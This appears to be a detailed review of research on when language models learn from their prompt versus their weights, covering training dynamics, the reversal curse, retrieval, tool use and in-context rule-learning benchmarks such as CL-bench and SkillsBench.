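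Late in training, the network uses its weights to choose among the labels in its prompt, a hybrid that the researchers call "context-constrained in-weights learning". A tester who only swapped the labels would conclude that the network ignores its prompt, while one who only removed the correct label would conclude that the network depends on the prompt.

The hybrid also uses part of the induction circuit described earlier, which in-context learning relied on here. When the model switched to the hybrid, the circuit's second layer hardly changed, but the first-layer heads began attending to the current token instead of the previous one.

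This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears even though another strategy later replaces it. When the researchers randomised the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, a new network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on the ordinary task. Timing also matters, because networks in which the hybrid had already fully formed never developed in-context learning when the researchers switched them to bursty data.

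The work also suggested that in-context learning can be kept from fading by putting an exact copy of the query's drawing in the prompt. Normally the prompt contains different drawings of the same character, which are harder to match to the query. With an exact copy, in-context learning lasted, and in a 12-layer network it showed no sign of decline.

### Choosing the predictor with the lower expected error

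Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, offer a theory that covers many of these results. Their simplified model contains two predictors and a gate:

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\, g(x) + (1 - \alpha(\tilde{x}))\, h(\tilde{x})$$

Here $x$ is the query and $\tilde{x}$ is the query together with its prompt. The in-weights predictor $g$ uses only the query. The in-context predictor $h$ mixes the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. The gate $\alpha$ (unrelated to the Zipf exponent) is 1 if the expected error of $g$ on new data is no higher than that of $h$, and 0 otherwise.

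A small case shows how the gate switches. Suppose there are ten possible labels, and the query's character has had the same label each of the $N$ times it has appeared. A standard estimator that the paper uses for $g$ then gives that label a probability of

$$\frac{N + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N + 5}$$

Suppose also that the prompt has eight examples, seven of them with the right label, and that $h$ weights them equally. Then $h$ gives the right label a probability of 7/8, or 87.5%. After 10 appearances $g$ gives it only 10.5/15, or 70%, so the gate chooses the prompt. After 31 appearances $g$ reaches 31.5/36, which is also 87.5%, and from then on the gate chooses the weights. If only half the labels in the prompt were right, $g$ would match $h$ after four appearances.

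The same arithmetic explains how both strategies can coexist for a time and why reliance on the prompt then fades. A character that appears once in a hundred sequences reaches 31 appearances after about 3,100 sequences, while one that is a hundred times rarer needs about 310,000. Between those two points, the gate uses the weights for the common character and the prompt for the rare one. With more training, the rare character also becomes familiar, and the gate uses the weights for both.

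A real network has no access to its future errors. The researchers proved that, in their simplified model, ordinary gradient-based training can still learn a nearly optimal gate, because it tests the predictors on each new example before using that example to update them.

They also trained transformers on artificial data with five common and five rare classes. In-context learning disappeared sooner for the common classes, as the theory predicts. It did not disappear when the inputs were noisy enough to keep memorised answers unreliable.

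The theory does not cover the case where both predictors can become perfect, which Singh and colleagues studied in 2023. If all eight labels in the example above were right and $h$ averaged them, $g$ could only approach $h$'s accuracy, so switching the gate to $g$ would not improve predictions. An experiment on Omniglot images with heavy noise also went against the theory. A network trained only to memorise never beat one trained only to use the prompt, yet the ordinary transformer still lost its in-context learning as the data grew.

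### Reliable prompts and changing tasks

In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) varied two things during training: cue reliability, which is how well the examples in a prompt identify the right answer, and environmental stability, which is how much the task stays the same from one training step to the next. The idea comes from biology. Evolution can fix a trait that suits a constant environment, while a changing environment favours organisms that adjust to cues during their lives. Water fleas, for instance, grow a protective helmet when they detect chemicals released by predators.

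One of their tasks was to predict a point on a wave from ten other points. The other gave each Omniglot character a label of 0 or 1, and the label could flip as training went on. To see which source a network used, the researchers wrote prompts that contradicted the current training task and measured the error of each answer against both. The preference score is

$$S_{\text{ICL}} = \frac{E_{\text{IWL}}}{E_{\text{ICL}} + E_{\text{IWL}}}$$

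where $E_{\text{ICL}}$ is the error relative to the answer that the prompt implies, and $E_{\text{IWL}}$ the error relative to the answer that training implies. If the prompt implies 1, training implies 0 and the network predicts 0.8, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64. The score is then 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, which means that the network relied almost entirely on the prompt.

By the end of training, networks in stable environments mostly relied on their weights, while those in changing environments relied on the prompt if its examples were accurate. The one exception was that when the Omniglot labels in the prompt were always right, networks kept using them even if no label ever changed. In that case, using the prompt worked as well as using the weights and was easier to learn.

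Ease of learning also determined which strategy came first. On Omniglot with stable labels, networks relied first on the prompt and then moved towards their weights, as Singh and colleagues had found. On a moderately stable wave task, they started with their weights and moved towards the prompt. Ku and colleagues attribute this to how hard each strategy is to learn, which they measured as the total loss a network accumulates when trained on data that strongly favour that strategy. In Omniglot, learning to match two images is easier than memorising 1,623 labels. A network can memorise a single wave quickly, but needs a more complex circuit to fit a curve to examples in the prompt.

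The researchers tested this explanation by cutting the number of characters to 100, which made memorising easier. The networks now relied on their weights at first and switched to the prompt later. In-context learning can therefore replace in-weights learning as well as be replaced by it.

### What carries over to large models

Memorised facts can also override the prompt in a real language model. Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight statements of where someone lives, including that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then stated in the prompt that Kaitlyn lives in "Kjheergg", an invented city, and asked where she lives. The original model answered "Kjheergg", but the fine-tuned model favoured Kingston by about ten to one. This did not happen for every name, and the fine-tuned model nearly always followed the prompt when it named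 a well-known city such as Toronto. The test was small, but it suggests that the outcome depends on both how plausible the prompt is and how well the model has memorised the fact.

Frequency probably matters in language models too. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites Yu and colleagues (2023), who linked how often these models give memorised answers to how often the names involved appear in their training text.

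There is much less reason to expect in-context learning to fade in large models. In 2023, Singh and colleagues knew of no documented case. They pointed out that language has a great many rare words and a skewed distribution, both of which delayed the fading in their experiments. Developers also often penalise large weights and usually check performance on tasks that need in-context learning, so they could notice a decline.

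The strict trade-off does not carry over to large language models, which plainly learn both in context and in their weights. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) suggests one way they might combine the two: the weights store simple word statistics, and the context determines how much each earlier word counts. The thresholds may also differ, since Stephanie Chan and colleagues warn that even for small networks the best Zipf exponent may change with the training set-up. Model size also matters in ways that these experiments do not show. The larger models that Wei and colleagues tested were better at following reversed labels in the prompt, although their weights presumably held stronger associations to override.

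Developers can still influence the balance through the data they choose. The robotics company Skild AI found that prompting with a demonstration works better than prompting with words, but only after the model has had enough training data. *Contrast Matters* (2026) fine-tuned language models and varied the examples shown with each training item. Models that always saw examples similar to the item copied labels from the context more, and did worse when the examples were unrelated. When the examples were random or a contrasting mix, copying declined during training and gave way to in-weights or in-context learning.

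## Given the same information, which route generalises better?

A fair comparison gives both routes the same model, examples and test. Many early comparisons used different models. They prompted GPT-3 with examples, fine-tuned a model 500 times smaller, such as RoBERTa-large, and concluded that in-context learning generalises better to test questions unlike the examples. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, repeated the comparison with 16 examples for each route and seven sizes of one model, OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion weights.

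The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do quite well on ordinary examples of this task by answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words, so the researchers also tested on pairs that defeat this shortcut. ("The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge".)

With examples from the RTE dataset, fine-tuning a model with 6.7 billion weights beat prompting the same model by 12 percentage points on this harder test. Fine-tuning also led by 11 points at 13 billion weights, but prompting led by 2 at 30 billion. The largest prompted model beat the smallest fine-tuned one by 11 points, so comparing models of different sizes could produce the earlier conclusion. These results are weaker evidence for fine-tuning than they seem, because the prompted models from 125 million to 6.7 billion weights had almost identical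 scores, and most of them had probably learned very little from their prompts.

The fine-tuning also has to be thorough. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that some studies in which prompting did better had fine-tuned the model for only one to five passes through the data. Mosbach and colleagues used 40 passes. Equalising computation is harder, because the two routes use it at different stages.

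### One fact, asked backwards

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on the invented sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model can then complete the sentence when given her name, but it usually fails when asked who directed the film. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) documented this failure using fictitious celebrities, with names and descriptions paired at random so that the facts could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. After fine-tuning on sentences of the form "A is B", models given a prompt of the form "B is" were no more likely to produce the right name than random words, according to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

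Let $A$ be the name and $B$ the description. Fine-tuning lowers the loss $-\log p(B \mid A)$, so it raises the probability of the description after the name. Bayes' rule connects this to the reversed question:

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 directors with one film each, all equally likely to come up. For each director, the model gives the right film a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining films. Each film then has an overall probability of 1/1,000, and the formula gives Daphne Barrington a probability of $0.9 \times 0.001 / 0.001$, or 90%. Someone who applied the formula would answer the reversed question as accurately as the original one.

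A language model trained on sentences that give a name and then a description can fail to produce the name when given the description, because no training example put the name after the description. The failure depends partly on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a test where Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, scored 0%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

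The model can easily answer the same question when the sentence is in the prompt. Attention lets it use every earlier token as it processes the question, so it can match the film's title and find the name beside it, whichever came first.

### Invented facts in the prompt or in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this contrast on a wider range of inferences in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They then scored its answers by comparing the probabilities it assigned to several candidates, without showing it the candidates.

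| Material | Test | Result with the data in the prompt | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 examples about fictitious celebrities | Find the name that fits a description, out of four | Nearly perfect | Near zero |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Decide whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp | Better than fine-tuning, by a smaller margin | Weaker than the prompt |
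| 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Find the valid conclusion, out of six | Much better than fine-tuning | Above chance |
| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories | Rephrased facts, reversals, syllogisms and thinly described categories | Moderately better overall | Above chance on reversals |

The near-zero score on celebrities is worse than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Some of the celebrities appeared in both orders during training, so their names had come at the end of sentences. The fine-tuned model scored below chance because it had learned to use those names as answers and always chose one of them, whatever the description.

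Fine-tuning did better on syllogisms because word association sometimes leads to a valid conclusion. After "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", "All X include Z" is a natural continuation and correct. If "some" replaces "all", the same association suggests a conclusion that does not follow.

The articles disguised real knowledge with invented words, so that "gruds" stood for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded. Fine-tuning alone got some reversals right here, which qualifies the finding of Berglund and colleagues. Related facts probably helped. For example, a model that has read only that birds include eagles has another way to connect eagles with birds if it has also learned that eagles have wings. When the articles said only which larger category a category belonged to, neither route did well and the prompt's advantage was minimal.

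The two routes did not use exactly the same data. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because longer prompts caused interference and many documents repeated the same facts. The researchers tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash and a smaller version of it.

### Writing out the inferences before training

As a remedy, the same study proposes letting the model draw inferences in context and then fine-tuning it on those inferences as well as the original data. The researchers prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also produced "zax are shorter than trillips". They also put the whole dataset in the prompt and asked what followed from combining one particular document with the others.

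Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did about as well as the prompt on the celebrities, and in many cases better on the category hierarchy. It even helped with rephrased versions of facts from the original training data. The extra sentences added no information from outside the dataset. They stated what the facts already implied, in a form that gradient descent could use. (Context distillation, which comes up later, also trains a model on output it produced with the help of a prompt.)

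Splitting the enlarged documents into single sentences also helped. If a rephrased fact comes right after the original, the model can predict it from the context, so the loss is low and the weights change little. Without the added inferences, splitting sometimes made the results worse.

Someone still has to anticipate which inferences will matter. The prompt used to generate rephrasings contained examples of reversals, and the tests included reversals. A hundred facts have a hundred reversals, but they also form 4,950 pairs that might each yield a new inference, and longer chains of reasoning add many more possibilities.

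Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, used a mechanical alternative, training models on every text both forwards and backwards while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This doubled the training text and greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They note that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, and attribute this to Zipf's law, because most facts are rare and so few of them appear in both directions. Their method needs no inferences from a model, but reversing the word order cannot supply the conclusion of a syllogism.

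### Bringing the original document back

In experiments from the 1920s to the 1940s, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored mazes and ignored the food and water in them. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right places. Psychologists call this latent learning, which is learning something useless for the current task that may help with a later one. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks are poor at it, and that the reversal failure is one example.

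They trained a small transformer from scratch on 20,000 statements relating pairs of things and on 19,800 of their reversals, holding out the other 200 for testing. The network learned the forward statements and could reverse a statement that appeared in its context. But without the forward statement in context, it scored close to zero on the held-out reversals. Lack of practice at reversing cannot explain this, since the network had trained on so many reversals.

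The researchers then gave the network something like episodic memory, the memory people have of particular events. They put the relevant training document back into the context, along with some irrelevant ones, and the network did very well on the missing reversals. This worked only if training had also taught the network to use its context. In the successful version, one training document in eight contained both a statement and its reversal. Without those documents, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12%.

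In a harder test, closer to the experiments with rats, agents learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze and then had to find the other five, which they had often passed. Retrieving earlier runs through the maze helped significantly, but the agents were still much worse at finding these objects than the ones they had trained on.

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that the retrieved documents included a relevant one. A real system has to find one itself and may fail. But retrieval has an advantage over adding inferences to the training data, because nobody has to guess future questions. The system keeps the original document and works out what follows from it when a question arrives.

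### Learning a pattern from many strings

These results favour the prompt for learning facts. Ghosh and colleagues used artificial languages to test how well models learn a pattern. The rules of one language turn a symbol into "9 8 7" or "8 7" with equal probability, and another into "3 1" or "1 2 3". Higher-level rules put these blocks in various orders. A model received strings from the language, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, without any instructions.

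The researchers checked whether a model gave correct strings a lower loss than incorrect ones that differed by a single edit. Their score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. They did not compare losses across the two routes because a prompt and a weight update can each lower the loss for reasons unrelated to the grammar.

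The 18 models tested had between 0.5 and 13 billion weights. Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, brought all their scores above 0.99. In-context learning scores varied much more. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, model-family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. With equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning was better in most models, and its lead grew with the number of examples. Three models with about 7 billion weights came close to their fine-tuned versions using the prompt alone.

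The researchers then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on strings from the new languages. The two routes did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. This tie is consistent with the results on reversals, because the training strings contain no information about which rules will change, so neither route could work out the new grammar. In the reversal tests, "Daphne Barrington is the director" does contain the answer to who the director is, and the difficulty is in using it.

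### Similar accuracy, different habits

Models can be equally accurate even when they have learned different things. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. If each pair is plotted as a point on a grid, a straight line separates the points labelled "Baz" from those labelled "Rud". The model had to infer the line's position from up to 200 examples of each label. It received the same examples in the same order for in-context learning and fine-tuning, and its accuracy on new points rose at a similar rate in both.

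With few examples, the prompted model tended to give a new pair the same label as an earlier pair that shared a number with it. It also favoured a diagonal boundary, as if the task were to say which number is larger. When the true line was at 30 or 60 degrees, the model's boundary shifted towards 45. The fine-tuned model also did better at some angles than others, but it was less biased towards the diagonal.

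The order of the examples could override everything else in the prompt. When the labels strictly alternated, the model gave every pair it was asked about the next label in the alternation, even if the prompt had already shown that pair with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

The fine-tuned and prompted models also differed internally. After fine-tuning, the middle layers' vectors for the inputs pointed in two opposite directions, one for each label, and lost much of the other information about the inputs. The prompted model's vectors kept more of the differences between inputs. This might explain why fine-tuned models sometimes struggle when a later question needs information that was irrelevant to the training task, but the evidence is only correlational.

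Earlier work described such habits in terms of rules and exemplars. Suppose a red square is labelled A, and a blue square and a blue circle are labelled B. Colour alone explains all three labels, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule will label a red circle A. A learner that compares whole examples has no clear answer, because the red circle shares its colour with an A and its shape with a B.

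*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) found that small transformers trained on artificial data relied more on rules when generalising from their weights and more on similarity to examples when generalising from context. In transformers trained on language, in-context learning was also largely rule-based, especially in larger models. How a model generalises from context therefore depends on its earlier training. Pre-training on text is probably why Llama 3 tends to infer rules from context, and why it tends to infer the wrong one from a list of alternating labels.

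### From a few examples to thousands

Early comparisons could not use many more than a few dozen examples in the prompt. In Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, 32 examples from RTE exceeded OPT's window of 2,048 tokens. They could fine-tune on 128 examples, and the larger models kept improving on the harder test.

Longer context windows made room for many more examples in the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues' *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) reported gains from using hundreds or thousands, including on the task that Confavreux and colleagues later adapted. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* tested four language models on nine kinds of formal task with up to 100 examples, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples.

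However, more examples do not always help a prompted model. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a procedure for transforming formulas, loosely like differentiation, and tested models on combinations absent from the examples. Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning with few examples, but its results stayed much the same as the number grew, while fine-tuning improved. Ghosh and colleagues found that repeating the same strings in a prompt made results worse, whereas fine-tuning benefits from many passes over the same data.

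Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a way to analyse such results. They measure learning by how many bits it saves when encoding the correct answer, where an answer with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. For either route, the average saving is

$$\text{gain} = \text{bits stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

The bits stored are the information about the answer that the context or weights contain. Prior repair is the benefit of learning which answers are common in general. Even examples with random labels can provide this benefit, which fits the results of Min and colleagues. Decoding loss is what the model loses by using the stored information imperfectly.

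In the example with 1,000 equally likely directors, the model's log loss on the right name starts at about 10 bits. If the sentence is in the prompt and the model gives Daphne Barrington a probability of 90%, the loss falls to 0.15 bits. After fine-tuning, the weights contain the link between her and the film, since the model can complete the original sentence. But the loss on the reversed question is still about 10 bits, so the model decodes almost none of the stored information when answering it.

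If all the examples fit into a transformer's context window, the prompt can contain all their information. Fine-tuning can then generalise better only by making better use of the same examples. This plausibly explains the results on the artificial languages, where the prompt contained the strings but many models learned too little of the grammar from them.

Chlon and Huang also compared methods for predicting air pressure on aircraft wings. With 32 example designs, a model that read them as context did better in two runs out of three. With 128, a different model that was trained on the designs did better in every run. Because the models differed, the result does not isolate the effect of the route, but it fits a pattern in which training catches up as data accumulate.

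The choice of examples can matter more than their number. Chlon and Huang measured how well a network that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes predicted one small feature. Adding one patch of points that covered the feature cut the prediction loss from 4.99 to 0.05 bits per location, while adding eight patches that missed it raised the loss to 9.06.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the material is a set of facts or a pattern. All the strings in an artificial language follow the same few rules, so their gradient steps tend to reinforce one another, and the model is tested on those same rules. Facts about different directors don't reinforce one another in this way. The category hierarchy lies in between, which may be why fine-tuning worked for some reversals there.

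Prompting has the clearest advantage over fine-tuning when a test requires the model to use information in a new form, such as by reversing a sentence or drawing a conclusion from two separate statements. But on the invented procedure for formulas, both routes handled new combinations about as well as new examples of familiar ones. The training examples had shown the model how to carry out each step, and it only had to combine the steps.

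Model size affects learning from the prompt more than it affects fine-tuning. In a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, in-context learning did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. But larger or newer models don't always learn better from prompts. Ghosh and colleagues found that Mistral's model with 7 billion weights learned better from prompts than its model with 12 billion, and that Llama 2 did better than the newer Llama 3.1 at a similar size. Several newer or larger models also did worse than Llama 3 on the number pairs.

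Some of this variation comes from the symbols in the prompt. When Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same grammar in tokens that models had rarely met in pre-training, performance fell most with in-context learning, while fine-tuning remained reliable. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues found that replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words sharply lowered models' scores when the information was in the prompt. Their other tests used invented words, so they may understate how well a prompt works with ordinary ones.

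Natural-language tests are also harder to interpret because a model may have seen the test material in pre-training. Ghosh and colleagues repeated their comparison on one of the datasets that Mosbach and colleagues had used. Fine-tuning generalised better to unfamiliar examples there, whereas it had tied with in-context learning on the artificial languages. However, they found signs of pre-training contamination in the dataset and no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar examples.

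Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues left newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to future work. Such a model might recall the original sentence about Daphne Barrington while reasoning and read the answer from its own context. But when asked about the film, it would first have to recall her name, which fine-tuned models fail to do.

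## Can an agent learn a new tool or rule system from what is written in its prompt?

A language model outputs only text, so an agent acts through tools, which are programs that run when the model writes a request in the right form. Developers keep adding and changing tools, so an agent will often encounter one that the model's training data did not cover. To use it, the agent needs to know what each command does, which settings it accepts and which steps must come first. The agent's harness can then put the tool's manual in the context.

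### From description to call to result

In *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a tool has a name, a list of the parameters it accepts and documentation of what it does. Suppose a user asks where Thierry de Sienne was born, and the agent has a tool that searches a database of biographies.

1. The harness puts the database tool's description in the context, along with the question.
2. The model writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and a value for each parameter. Here the call asks for the birthplace of Thierry de Sienne, and special markers set it apart from ordinary text.
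3. The harness recognises the markers, runs the search and adds the result, "Germany", to the context. If the model got the format wrong, the harness adds an error message.
4. The model continues from the longer context. It can answer the user or make another call.

The model writes a call in the same way as any other text, so editing the description can change the call.

### The habit of calling tools

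To use a new tool, an agent needs a general habit of noticing when a tool would help, writing a well-formed call and using the result. It learns this habit in training. It also needs to know about the particular tool, which it can read about in the prompt.

Early systems learned to use tools through training that changed their weights. In *Toolformer* (2023), a language model inserted possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. The researchers kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and fine-tuned the model on that text. *Gorilla* and *ToolLLM*, also from 2023, fine-tuned models to call large collections of software interfaces, with more than 16,000 in *ToolLLM*. That same year, Hsieh and colleagues gave models only the tools' documentation in the prompt, in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large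 Language Models*. The models used new tools about as well with documentation as with worked examples.

Models can learn to call a tool with very little training. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing language models to query a database, and the models learned the form of the call in fewer than 20 training steps. But the training examples have to be varied. When the researchers trained tiny networks from scratch on fewer than about 1,000 facts, the networks memorised the answers even though they could have looked them up. On a database with new facts, these networks did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. Networks trained on more facts learned to write queries that also worked on unfamiliar databases. Stephanie Chan and colleagues found that variety had a similar effect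 in training on handwritten characters.

Studies disagree about how far the habit carries over. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) reports that training improved models' tool use without lowering their scores on six general tests. *ToLeaP* (2025) finds that models failed to apply their experience with familiar tools to new ones, and attributes this to shortcuts learned in training. It also warns that training a model on one system's call format can weaken its general language ability.

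The kind of knowledge in the context also matters. In *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling via Experiential Knowledge Integration*, Hao, Jin and colleagues compared several kinds of knowledge drawn from experience with tools. Simple knowledge about specific cases gave strong and reliable gains, while abstract knowledge about users' intentions helped little.

### Memorising a database or looking things up

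Developers can also train the contents of a database into the weights. Houliston and colleagues proved that this has a limit that does not apply to lookup. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany". A model that recalls every fact from its weights needs at least $P$ of them, where

$$P \geq \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b} \sum_{a} \log_2 |\mathcal{V}_a|$$

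Here $|\mathcal{N}|$ is the number of names, $|\mathcal{V}_a|$ is the number of values attribute $a$ can take, and $b$ is the number of bits in each weight. The proof is a counting argument. There are at most $2^{bP}$ different settings of $P$ weights. If any person can have any combination of values, there are $\left(\prod_a |\mathcal{V}_a|\right)^{|\mathcal{N}|}$ possible databases, and each needs its own setting of the weights. Taking logarithms of both counts gives the formula.

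In Houliston and colleagues' experiments, each person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Storing these four facts takes about 31 bits per person (2.8 + 14.0 + 7.7 + 6.6). They cite evidence that language models store only about 2 bits per weight in practice. At that rate, a million people would need nearly 16 million weights, or about 16 per person. The small networks they trained needed roughly twice as many, at about 8 more weights for every extra fact, or 33 per person.

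For a model that can query the database, the number of weights needed doesn't depend on the number of people or values. The researchers describe a transformer with at most eight layers that identifies which attribute the question is about, writes the matching query, copies the name into it using an induction head, and copies the returned value into the answer. Its number of weights grows at most with the square of the number of attributes.

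The limit on memorising assumes facts with no pattern. If relatives share a birthplace and an address, a model can store those facts more compactly, and the experiments confirmed this. The result for lookup assumes that questions follow fixed templates and that the database returns the right value for every well-formed query. It shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. The proof also assumes that the query format is stored in the weights and only the facts are stored outside, so it doesn't show whether a model could learn the format from a manual.

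Houliston and colleagues also compared memorising and lookup in existing models with between 135 million and 8 billion weights. Memorising up to 50,000 facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Small models lost the most, and larger models' scores fell once they had memorised more than about 10,000 facts. Learning to query a database left the scores almost unchanged, but each answer then requires extra text and a database call that a model that has memorised the fact doesn't need.

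### Rules that exist only in the context

A model only has to copy a value that a database returns, but to use a manual for a new rule system, it has to find all the rules that apply and follow them together. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test this. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, such as product manuals, legal codes and experimental data.

Experts kept the material new in three ways. They invented some of it, including the legal system of a fictional country and a new programming language. They altered real material, for example by changing historical events or technical specifications. They also used obscure or very recent documents. When the researchers gave a model the tasks without the contexts, it solved fewer than 1% of them.

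For each task, the experts wrote a list of yes-or-no checks, 16.6 on average, and a model had to pass all of them. This standard is strict, since a model that passed each of 17 independent checks 92% of the time would still fail about three tasks in four. GPT-5.1 applied the checks. Two other models agreed with its verdicts more than 90% of the time, and human reviewers judged it more than 90% accurate. But with scores this low, an error rate near 10% would matter.

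The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 solved the most, at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory texts, where the rules are explicit and the model has to find and apply them. Most scored below 15% on invented mathematics. The models averaged 11.8% on tasks that required working out a law from data or acting in a simulated environment.

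One task gave Gemini 3 Pro the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wanted to send hazardous material in gusting wind and told the model to bypass the safety checks with the function `force_launch_override()`. The model correctly refused, because the documentation contains no such function. But the alternative it wrote left out the mandatory request for airspace and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. Its response passed two of the task's four checks.

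Not all later scores are higher. LLM Stats' *CL-bench*, a leaderboard page from June 2026, lists 20.5% for MiniMax M3, but a method published in July raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14%. These models date from 2025 or the first half of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the newest models can learn from a manual. Comparisons between methods on the same model should apply better to newer models.

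Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test that extends the idea to less orderly material. Its 405 tasks are based on everyday messages, fragmentary notes and records of people's activities. *CLBench-V* adds images, and the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1 overall.

### Requirements scattered through the document

The July method came from an analysis of why models fail at CL-bench. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 passed 76% of the individual checks but only 22.55% of the tasks. Many failures were near misses, including 281 tasks where the model failed only one check.

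In about three quarters of those 281 tasks, the missed check concerned what the researchers call a specification, a local rule about an answer's form, order or completeness, or the procedure behind it. For example, when a user asks an agent to record anomalies in a stream of events, the manual might require the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever an event number is missing. An agent that notices the gap but omits the label fails even though its content is right.

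Zhong and colleagues traced 95.5% of the specifications to the context, so the experts had rarely graded on hidden preferences. However, a model could not have inferred 76.7% of the specifications from the user's question. This may explain why none of the twelve existing methods they tried for retrieving, reorganising or checking material improved on the plain prompt by more than one percentage point. A search guided by the question tends to find passages about event numbers and miss the page on labels.

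The researchers' own method has the model list every obligation in the context, write a draft, check it against the list and repair any violations. GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.55% to 28.14%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%. When the researchers swapped in lists from other tasks, scores fell below those of the plain prompt. General self-criticism with the same amount of computation gave no gain, so the improvement came from having the right list, not just from extra computation.

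In Chlon and Huang's terms, the context already held the information and the model was losing it in decoding. It is less clear that specifications are a special weakness. GPT-5.1 met about 77% of the specifications across the types that Zhong and colleagues list, close to its 76% on all checks. Specifications make up more than half of the checks, and their number may explain much of their negative effect on results.

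### Skill files written by people

A person who knows the work can also write down the procedure in advance. Anthropic introduced a standard format for this, Agent Skills, in October 2025. A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, SKILL.md, and optionally scripts, templates and reference material. The agent starts with a short description of each skill and opens the full file when it is relevant to the task. Because skills are ordinary files, the same skill can work with different models.

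*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents. Its 87 tasks come from eight fields, and most would take a human specialist at least an hour. Automated tests decide whether an agent has succeeded. Contributors supplied skills for a whole class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a specific task. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness on each task, three times with the skills and three times without.

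Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), probably because models had already learned more about those fields in training. On one task, replaying a record of cached prompts, success rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. The average probably overstates the benefit for an arbitrary task, because reviewers had discarded candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

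The harness affected how much skills helped a model. With Anthropic's Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 43.0% of the tasks without skills and 61.2% with them. With OpenHands, an open-source harness, its score rose only from 42.1% to 53.1%.

Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or 4 of the 54 attempts at a task, so chance may account for some of these cases. But the records of the attempts suggest that some skills lowered success by prescribing a needlessly heavy procedure, replacing a better approach the agent would have taken by default, or directing it to software it could not debug.

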